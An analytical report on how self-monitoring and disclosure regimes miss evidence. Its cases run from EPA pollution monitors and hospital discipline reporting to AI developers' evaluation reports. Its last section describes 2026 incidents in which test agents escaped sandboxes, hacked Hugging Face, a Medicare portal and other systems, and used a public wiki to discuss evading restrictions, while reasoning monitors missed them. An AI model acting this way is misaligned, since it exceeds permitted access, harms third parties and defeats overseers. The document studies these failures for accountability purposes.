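American states measure their own air quality for the EPA. If a county breaks the legal limits, the state has to impose expensive controls on factories there. Each monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it decides whether the air meets the standard. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it knows in advance which days are likely to be polluted.

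*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a pollution monitor in Jersey City that stopped for 13 days in September 2013, during traffic jams that officials had deliberately caused at the George Washington Bridge. An EPA investigation blamed an equipment malfunction. The researchers studied 21 pollution alerts in the city between 2007 and 2014 rather than trying to settle the cause of that stoppage. Away from the alerts, the monitor produced readings on 88 per cent of days. That share fell by 10 percentage points in the seven days around an alert, and by almost 29 on the alert day and the day before. To test whether chance could explain the drop, the researchers repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, and only 1.4 per cent of the sets produced so large a change.

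They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would flag about 68 monitors. The test flagged about 159 (11.7 per cent), and the excess came from monitors that lost readings around alerts. Fourteen metropolitan areas held 60 per cent of the flagged monitors. In Phoenix, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors and very few flags. The other monitors worked as steadily around alerts as at other times, so most agencies do not seem to be switching them off.

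When Mu and colleagues showed the EPA their findings, officials suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to get them ready for the pollution. This would explain why readings began to drop before the alert day, but it explains less well which monitors were flagged. A monitor in a county that was breaking the federal standards was 64 per cent more likely to be flagged than one elsewhere in the same state. Flagged monitors for fine particles also produced fewer readings in years of high average pollution, while unflagged ones showed no such link. The researchers could not predict the gaps from the weather. They accept that some flags are innocent, since those for carbon monoxide probably reflect ordinary seasonal shutdowns. Timing alone also cannot show what any particular official intended.

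The missing readings would probably have been higher than the recorded ones. Mu and colleagues used estimates of fine-particle pollution for the days when flagged monitors were off. The estimates exceeded the level of the annual standard on 23 per cent of those days. At the other monitors, estimated pollution was about the same on days with and without readings.

This evidence of avoidance is stronger than the evidence from injury logs because each monitor has a schedule, so researchers know exactly which readings are missing. Estimating how many unscheduled events, such as injuries, are missing takes other methods, which a later section covers.

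Complete and accurate records can also mislead if they cover unrepresentative periods. Some American air pollution monitors run only one day in six, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to reduce pollution when it would be measured.

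Giving outsiders control of monitoring does not always solve the problem. China transferred control of pollution monitoring stations from local governments to private firms chosen by the central government. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that the probability of a local government awarding contracts to the firm that monitored it then rose by 16.6 percentage points, on a base of 12.5 per cent. After such contracts, the fine-particle pollution reported by the stations fell by 6 per cent, while independent satellite measurements did not change.

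### Suspended doctors

When an American hospital restricts a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days, it must report this to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. A suspension of 30 days or less does not have to be reported. Other hospitals must check the database before taking on a doctor, so a report can damage a career. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, a hospital that fails to report risks losing legal protections for its reviews of doctors' work.

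Levine and Wolfe argued in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, that hospitals were avoiding the rule. According to a summary in Becker's ASC Review, *Study Finds Hospitals Fail to Report Physician Discipline*, nearly half of all hospitals had reported no doctors in more than 17 years. Federal officials had expected about 5,000 reports a year, but the average was 650. Levine and Wolfe blamed doctors' reluctance to inform on colleagues, and administrators who kept suspensions under 31 days.

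The gap between 650 and 5,000 is a poor measure of avoidance, because the officials made their estimate before the database opened and may have guessed too high. Research by the National Practitioner Data Bank found that larger hospitals were more likely to report doctors, and that rural hospitals were about 80 per cent less likely to do so than metropolitan ones. A small hospital with few doctors could go many years without a serious case, or might lack the staff to investigate one.

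A data bank official told a reporter he believed hospitals reported the actions they were required to report. When asked about suspensions that end just below the reporting threshold, he said "It happens", according to Consumer Watchdog. The two statements are consistent, since the law doesn't require a hospital to report a 29-day suspension.

The best test would be to look at how long suspensions last. If hospitals were avoiding the threshold, suspensions would cluster just below 31 days and dip just above it. Hospitals do not report the shorter suspensions to the data bank, so a researcher would need the hospitals' own files. Without them, there is testimony that hospitals avoid the threshold but no estimate of how often. Even a cluster might not show avoidance, because a month is a natural length for a suspension.

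Hospitals can also let a doctor resign, which they must report only if the resignation comes during an investigation or is meant to avoid one. Becker's Hospital Review says that some hospitals warn doctors to resign before an investigation begins. One health system broke this rule. It admitted to the Justice Department that it had placed two surgeons on leave, allowed them to resign and reported neither, according to *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt*, which adds that hospitals often misunderstand the requirements. The National Practitioner Data Bank's *Hospitals* explains that the data bank now asks administrators to attest that they have submitted every reportable action, but an administrator could do so truthfully even if the hospital ended every suspension on day 30.

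### Crashes involving driver-assistance systems

Since 2021, NHTSA, the American car-safety regulator, has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on. These systems steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and which killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The carmaker must report such a crash within five days of receiving notice of it. The 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report crashes whose only serious result was that the car needed towing, a change Consumer Reports objected to at the time.

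According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), "notice" under the order includes information from any source, such as a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. A company therefore cannot delay a report until it has finished investigating. But the order does not require companies to collect crash data, so it resembles the hypothetical law under which Developer A reports an intrusion and Developer B never learns of one.

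Some carmakers receive detailed data from their cars almost immediately after a crash. Others receive little, and may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the driving automation system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker with advanced data recording may therefore report more crashes than one without it.

Ford was receiving data from its cars but did not learn promptly of two fatal crashes involving its BlueCruise system. Its data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, according to the NTSB (2026), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators called, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for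 Automated Driving Systems*. The NTSB found that makers were not sufficiently aware of crashes involving such systems. Consumer Reports argues that makers can escape the duty to report by not collecting the data, and wants the duty to cover any maker technically able to receive it.

The Ford case shows that the rule allows this, but not that Ford designed its system to exploit it. The investigators found that Ford had built the data programmes to evaluate its system internally, so they were "never intended to serve L2 SGO requirements" (NHTSA's order). There is no public evidence that a carmaker has reduced its data collection because of the order.

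Detailed data does not guarantee prompt reports either. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had reported some crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that October, describes the late reports as numerous. A technical fault is plausible, but the delays alone do not show whether the cause was a fault or reluctance to report.

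Nobody has measured how much of the difference in reported crashes between makers comes from their data systems. That would require knowing how many miles each maker's customers drive with the system on, a figure NHTSA does not collect. A maker may report more crashes because it has more cars on the road, because its system is more dangerous, or because it hears about more of its crashes. NHTSA accepts that its counts do not support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says it uses them as an early warning of possible defects.

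In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash. Manufacturers already have to disclose crashes, and this would also require them to collect the data, which would make the share of crashes each one captures more similar. In May, NHTSA said it would leave the order unchanged for now and rejected requests for independent verification of the reports, partly because checking would delay them. It does compare the reports with police records, news stories and customer complaints, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

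## Do AI developers run or record fewer evaluations than they could?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain AI tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. Unlike the American order on car crashes, the law requires employers to produce evidence as well as disclose it. But each employer decides whether the law covers its own tool, and researchers who searched for the audits found very few.

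Frontier developers decide much of what they test and publish. A result can be missing because nobody ran the test or because the developer kept the result private, and outsiders usually can't tell which. A developer can also publish a result from a test too weak to reveal a problem.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's AI bias audit law covers a hiring tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). For example, a bank that tells its recruiters to treat a CV-scoring tool's score as the most important factor needs an audit. Another bank could use the same software without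 an audit by telling its recruiters to give the score and the interview equal weight. An employer whose managers play the predominant role in decisions can properly say that the law doesn't cover it, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC's AI bias audit law*.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

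This does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, never heard of the law, or still been looking for an auditor. Others stopped using the tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The students could have overlooked a web page, and they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Outsiders don't know whether an employer uses a covered tool, so they cannot calculate what share of employers are violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

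There is better evidence that some employers commissioned audits and kept them private. The audits report an "impact ratio", the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

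Employers have a reason to hide a bad audit. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but other laws forbid discrimination in hiring, and a low impact ratio could help a regulator or a rejected applicant sue under them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation of Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and losing a discrimination case can cost far more.

Some employers lacked the data for a proper audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked under the law, mostly auditors. One interviewee described clients who did not collect data on ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive" and claimed that their tools therefore could not be biased. This is under-recording, though not clearly deliberate. Many companies are reluctant to hold sensitive data, and these clients seem to have misunderstood what an audit measures.

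Missing data can also make a published audit look better than it should. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. They showed that many tools with acceptable ratios could fall below 0.8 if the audits had included applicants of unknown race or sex. Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 women, but the employer knows the sex of only 200 of each. The tool advances 50 per cent of these men and 45 per cent of these women, a ratio of 0.9. If it advanced 50 per cent of the remaining men but only 30 per cent of the remaining women, the ratio for all applicants would be 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which removed the earlier results from public view.

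The city's enforcement would have found little of this. In June 2025 the head of the responsible agency told the city council that the agency had received few complaints about the law, was not an expert in AI and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). An audit by the State Comptroller that December found that 75 per cent of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations were rare. According to DLA Piper, the agency had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The official count of violations was evidently too low, but a review of 32 companies cannot show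 how many others use a covered tool without an audit.

### Results missing from model reports

Frontier developers usually publish a report, called a model card or system card, when they release a model. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked whether reports on models from 2024 included tests of dangerous capabilities both before and after the developer added safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Tests before safeguards estimate what the model could do for someone who bypasses them or steals its weights, while tests afterwards measure how well the safeguards work. If a model refuses 100 requests for help with a chemical weapon, only the earlier test can show whether it could have helped.

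OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave detailed results for the model both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for help with weapons, but did not say how often that version still refused, and gave no results for the finished models. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1, but did not say whether the model it tested had safeguards.

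*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test showing why results with and without safeguards both matter. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A report that gave only the knowledge scores would have made the two models look equally risky.

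These gaps show only what the companies did not publish. Google may have tested Gemini without safeguards and kept the results private. Cost may also explain the gaps. Developers often train a model to refuse while training its other skills, so they would have to build a version without safeguards specially for the test. The models in the review are several generations old, so the review cannot show how complete today's reports are.

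A developer can also run and publish a test that does not show whether a model is dangerous. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analysis of OpenAI's published tests of whether o1-preview could help someone make a biological weapon. The analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. A better test might compare how well people do with and without the model's help, but such studies are expensive, so a company could choose multiple-choice questions either to save money or to avoid bad news.

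### Disputes over updated models

Developers often change their models and must decide each time whether the change is big enough to need new tests. Writing for the Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their promises, Gallagher describes several disputes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the launch,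 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, the public used a new model for a week before seeing its evaluation results, though Google may have run the tests before the launch, as it said, and only published them late.

In February 2026 OpenAI classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics thought that, under OpenAI's framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Under OpenAI's reading, the company avoids an expensive obligation for as long as it lacks a good test. Nobody has shown that OpenAI delayed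 work on a test for this reason, and long-range autonomy is hard to measure.

In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent on MASK, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Like New York's employers, xAI decided for itself that the rule did not cover its product, but the score was public, so outsiders could object.

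Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to add costly safeguards, or even pause, if a model reached certain capability levels. This gave Anthropic an incentive to avoid classifying a model as having reached them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, who quotes him, Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His insider account is valuable, but the pressure he describes came from the cost of safeguards, and Anthropic would have felt it even if nobody outside the company ever saw a test result.

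The new version of the policy drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic had also published a separate document to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher says this document is much less detailed than the voluntary policy and ties no binding safeguards to its risk levels. SB 53 makes a developer's framework enforceable, so a company takes on less legal risk if it puts its more detailed promises in another document.

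### What staff say about choosing tests

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on why developers skip evaluations. It draws on interviews in September 2025 with ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One, from a commercial developer, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company played down work on bias because of the political climate. Another said that the environment was now a sensitive topic, and that companies published nothing about it because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others gave reasons such as too few researchers and a lack of good methods.

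The study covers social effects such as bias, privacy and energy use. Tests for dangerous capabilities may get more attention, because regulators ask for them and companies fear a disaster. The quotation about the environment also describes results that companies withhold, and a company that doesn't disclose its energy use probably still knows it from its electricity bills. The remark about product adoption does concern tests that nobody runs, but the stated reason is that the results would be of little use to the business.

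Reuel and colleagues also scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, from 0 for no evaluation of a subject to 3 for a detailed one. These reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. This comparison favors the outsiders, because the researchers found most of the outside evaluations by searching for work on those subjects. Changes in a single developer's reporting are better evidence. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The new American and European disclosure duties cannot have caused that fall directly, because none had taken effect.

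Nobody appears to have published a document in which a frontier developer decides against an evaluation because it would have to disclose the result. The interviews and disputes described here contain no such decision either. This is only weak evidence that such decisions don't happen, because the equivalent documents from Meta's social media business and the tobacco companies came out through leaks and lawsuits, often years later, and California's reporting rules have been in force only since January 2026.

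### Do disclosure rules encourage thin testing?

Companies have good commercial reasons to release a model quickly, so a safety report due on release day is likely to be rushed. A requirement to report at release can also miss the period of greatest risk. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for five months to write training code for its successor, and releases it in June. The public would see the test results only in June, or never if the developer kept the model for its own use. The requirement also gives companies a reason to describe a new model as a minor update, as the Midas Project suspects Google did with Deep Think.

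Penalties for false statements can encourage vagueness, because a developer that publishes a precise score and method gives its critics something to disprove. Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1 would be true whether the company had found nothing in a hundred careful experiments or in one poor one. It is reasonable to worry that SB 53 will encourage such vagueness, but Meta wrote its sentence in 2024, before the law existed, so companies evidently write vaguely without that incentive too.

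Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They want developers to report on models they use internally every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly, and they think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" in these reports. They reason that SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks from internal use, so regulators can use the written record against a company whose safety claims turn out to be false or incomplete. They also argue that developers benefit from finding dangerous practices early, because they can fix the problem before it causes an incident.

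The argument is plausible for outright lies, although a written record exposes a lie only if someone later finds contradicting evidence. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to check a report on models they cannot use. The argument is weaker for tests that a company never runs, since a report can be accurate and still describe very little. Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. Developers may therefore have little reason to lie about their findings but more reason to avoid investigating.

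Some developers have let outsiders look for problems in their systems, which they would not have done if they were determined to stay ignorant. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues report that METR also jointly assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and that all four let it use their strongest internal models.

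However, METR made concessions for that assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR offered the companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity, and objected to redactions only when it had strong grounds. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. These terms may have been needed to get four competitors to take part, and METR says future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. But if a fifth company had started the assessment and then left, readers of the report would probably not know.

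## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show about missing records?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed more cases in which AI agents had interfered with other people's systems. In several of these cases, nobody read the stored transcripts for weeks or months. The incidents therefore show more about whether developers read their records, and whom they tell afterwards, than about whether they keep records.

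### Anthropic's three searches

Anthropic began searching its own transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

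The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27, and the two it could initially reach had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, probably nobody would have learned of the April break-in. Once Anthropic looked, it took only a day to find the runs, so it could have found them much sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

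The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for it so that it could publish quickly, and the agent missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the batch in August, before the outside investigation began, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.

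Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. In September Anthropic reported that this search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring, but it has limits. Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it ran the scan, so finding them again was a fairly easy test. The review also depended on Claude's judgement. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model involved, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which the monitor treated as true.

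The stored transcripts also let Anthropic correct its own explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated. It withdrew that claim in September, after its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 carried on much as before when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If Anthropic had kept only a ticket headed "misconfigured test environment", it could not have run those experiments and would probably not have withdrawn its milder explanation.

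Nobody had read the transcripts earlier because Anthropic's monitoring concentrated on other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its efforts had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. A random sample of one run in ten, for example, would have had only about an even chance of including at least one of the seven runs in the four incidents.

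The evidence in Anthropic's case points to a lack of monitoring. After publishing a count that turned out to be wrong, Anthropic greatly widened its search, which a company that preferred not to know would be unlikely to do. But it started looking only after a competitor's disclosure, and almost everything known about the searches comes from Anthropic itself. METR has signed an agreement to investigate independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

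### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that around May 26 an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised on a server meant for distributing software. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the server in the same way. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

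On July 5, after the server crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, and a rebuilt version was running the next day. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. This is consistent with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, where people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

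OpenAI's staff had therefore seen the evidence and opened a security incident, but they did not recognise how important the evidence was. They handled the July 5 discovery largely as a software vulnerability, which they reported to the software's maker the next day. According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response. The engineer in the logistics example makes a similar mistake by reading the transcript but giving the ticket the wrong title.

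Monitoring was also limited. OpenAI used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning, but focused them on internal coding agents rather than research workloads such as evaluations. With hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The account as a whole suggests poor monitoring and misclassification. It gives no sign that staff wanted to avoid finding out what had happened, and they preserved the server's storage when they took the server offline.

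OpenAI says that it worked on its response with outside counsel and with experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Breached companies often use this arrangement so that legal privilege protects the investigation's findings. OpenAI still published a detailed technical report, with a timeline that includes warnings it missed, but outsiders cannot tell what the report left out.

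### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also searched its older records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents tabled in the Australian parliament describe a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review found that on June 18 an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government's systems did not detect the breach, and its investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

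OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach occurred, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, which points to a lack of monitoring. It then knew for 30 days before telling the government.

OpenAI attributed those 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable. The government also looked into agents' activity on three other Australian websites, which the deputy prime minister said appeared to be entirely normal. But Anthropic had notified the organisations it affected within three days of finding its first incidents. OpenAI also emailed its notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff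 did not see it for almost 36 hours. The Australian government then added its own delay, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach only nine days after the email.

OpenAI could have mentioned the Medicare breach sooner, when it replied on August 31 to questions from Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress. Casar had asked on August 10 about the security incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. In a footnote to the reply, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. Casar (2026) lists the questions the reply left unanswered, including how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone.

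Although OpenAI may still have been checking the facts on August 31, this is good evidence of delayed disclosure. OpenAI had searched for the breach and recorded it, so this is not evidence of under-recording.

### The German wiki

In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the next case while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. It was on DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit. Agents had made more than 15,000 edits there since May, discussing how to complete their tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. They used 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

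A moderator had started deleting the pages in June, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, which made the agents' activity easy to see. About half of the names referred to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud systems that OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers could trace this activity because the wiki kept records that OpenAI did not control. They could not have found the Medicare breach this way, because the agent left no public trace.

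OpenAI confirmed the activity on September 5, the day after the researchers published their report. Reuters had already reported, citing two sources, that OpenAI had known for weeks. Some employees may have known for longer. Nolan reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. The activity began in May and lasted six weeks to two months, so the shutdown would have been in June or July. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

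Four other sources told Reuters that attempts to widen OpenAI's internal review had met resistance, including from legal advisers, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*. If true, this is more serious than keeping a known incident quiet, because a narrower review produces less evidence. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

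OpenAI did not disclose the wiki activity publicly, but the claim that it avoided investigating remains unproven. That claim rests on unnamed sources who spoke to one news agency. OpenAI flatly denies it, though the denial covers only the legal team and the sources described wider resistance. That resistance could also have had an ordinary cause, since OpenAI's executives were still dealing with the Hugging Face breach. In Meta's case, a judge could read the researchers' messages about their lawyers' advice, but nobody has published similar messages from OpenAI.

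OpenAI explained its silence by saying that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and deployment. This is partly true. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The European Union's rules are broader, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, though it would not say when. OpenAI therefore seems to have informed a regulator that could demand a report, while the public learned of the incident from outsiders. This suggests a gap in the reporting rules, but the gap does not fully excuse OpenAI's silence, since Anthropic faced the same American laws in July and published its incidents within a week of finding them.

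On September 5 OpenAI also promised to publish a framework for reporting misalignment within weeks. It then released individual cases. ITPro reported six in mid-September, and Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June. To judge whether those 19 were most of its cases, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI chose them and how many it left out.

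Within hours of the wiki report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, had an AI agent search the web for the same odd names and phrases. He and other volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds are only a handful of posts, and the volunteers have not been able to link most of the sites to any company. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period he and his colleagues first described.

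Other outside work suggests that similar behaviour started earlier. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites a finding by Cable and colleagues, at an independent laboratory, that agents were probing public data providers for vulnerabilities as early as March. The agents did this when normal data retrieval failed, much as the agent at the Medicare portal did three months later.

### What outsiders could inspect

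OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to spend six days at its offices studying the Hugging Face incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the message board activity in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the investigators could not examine why the company had missed the earlier warnings.

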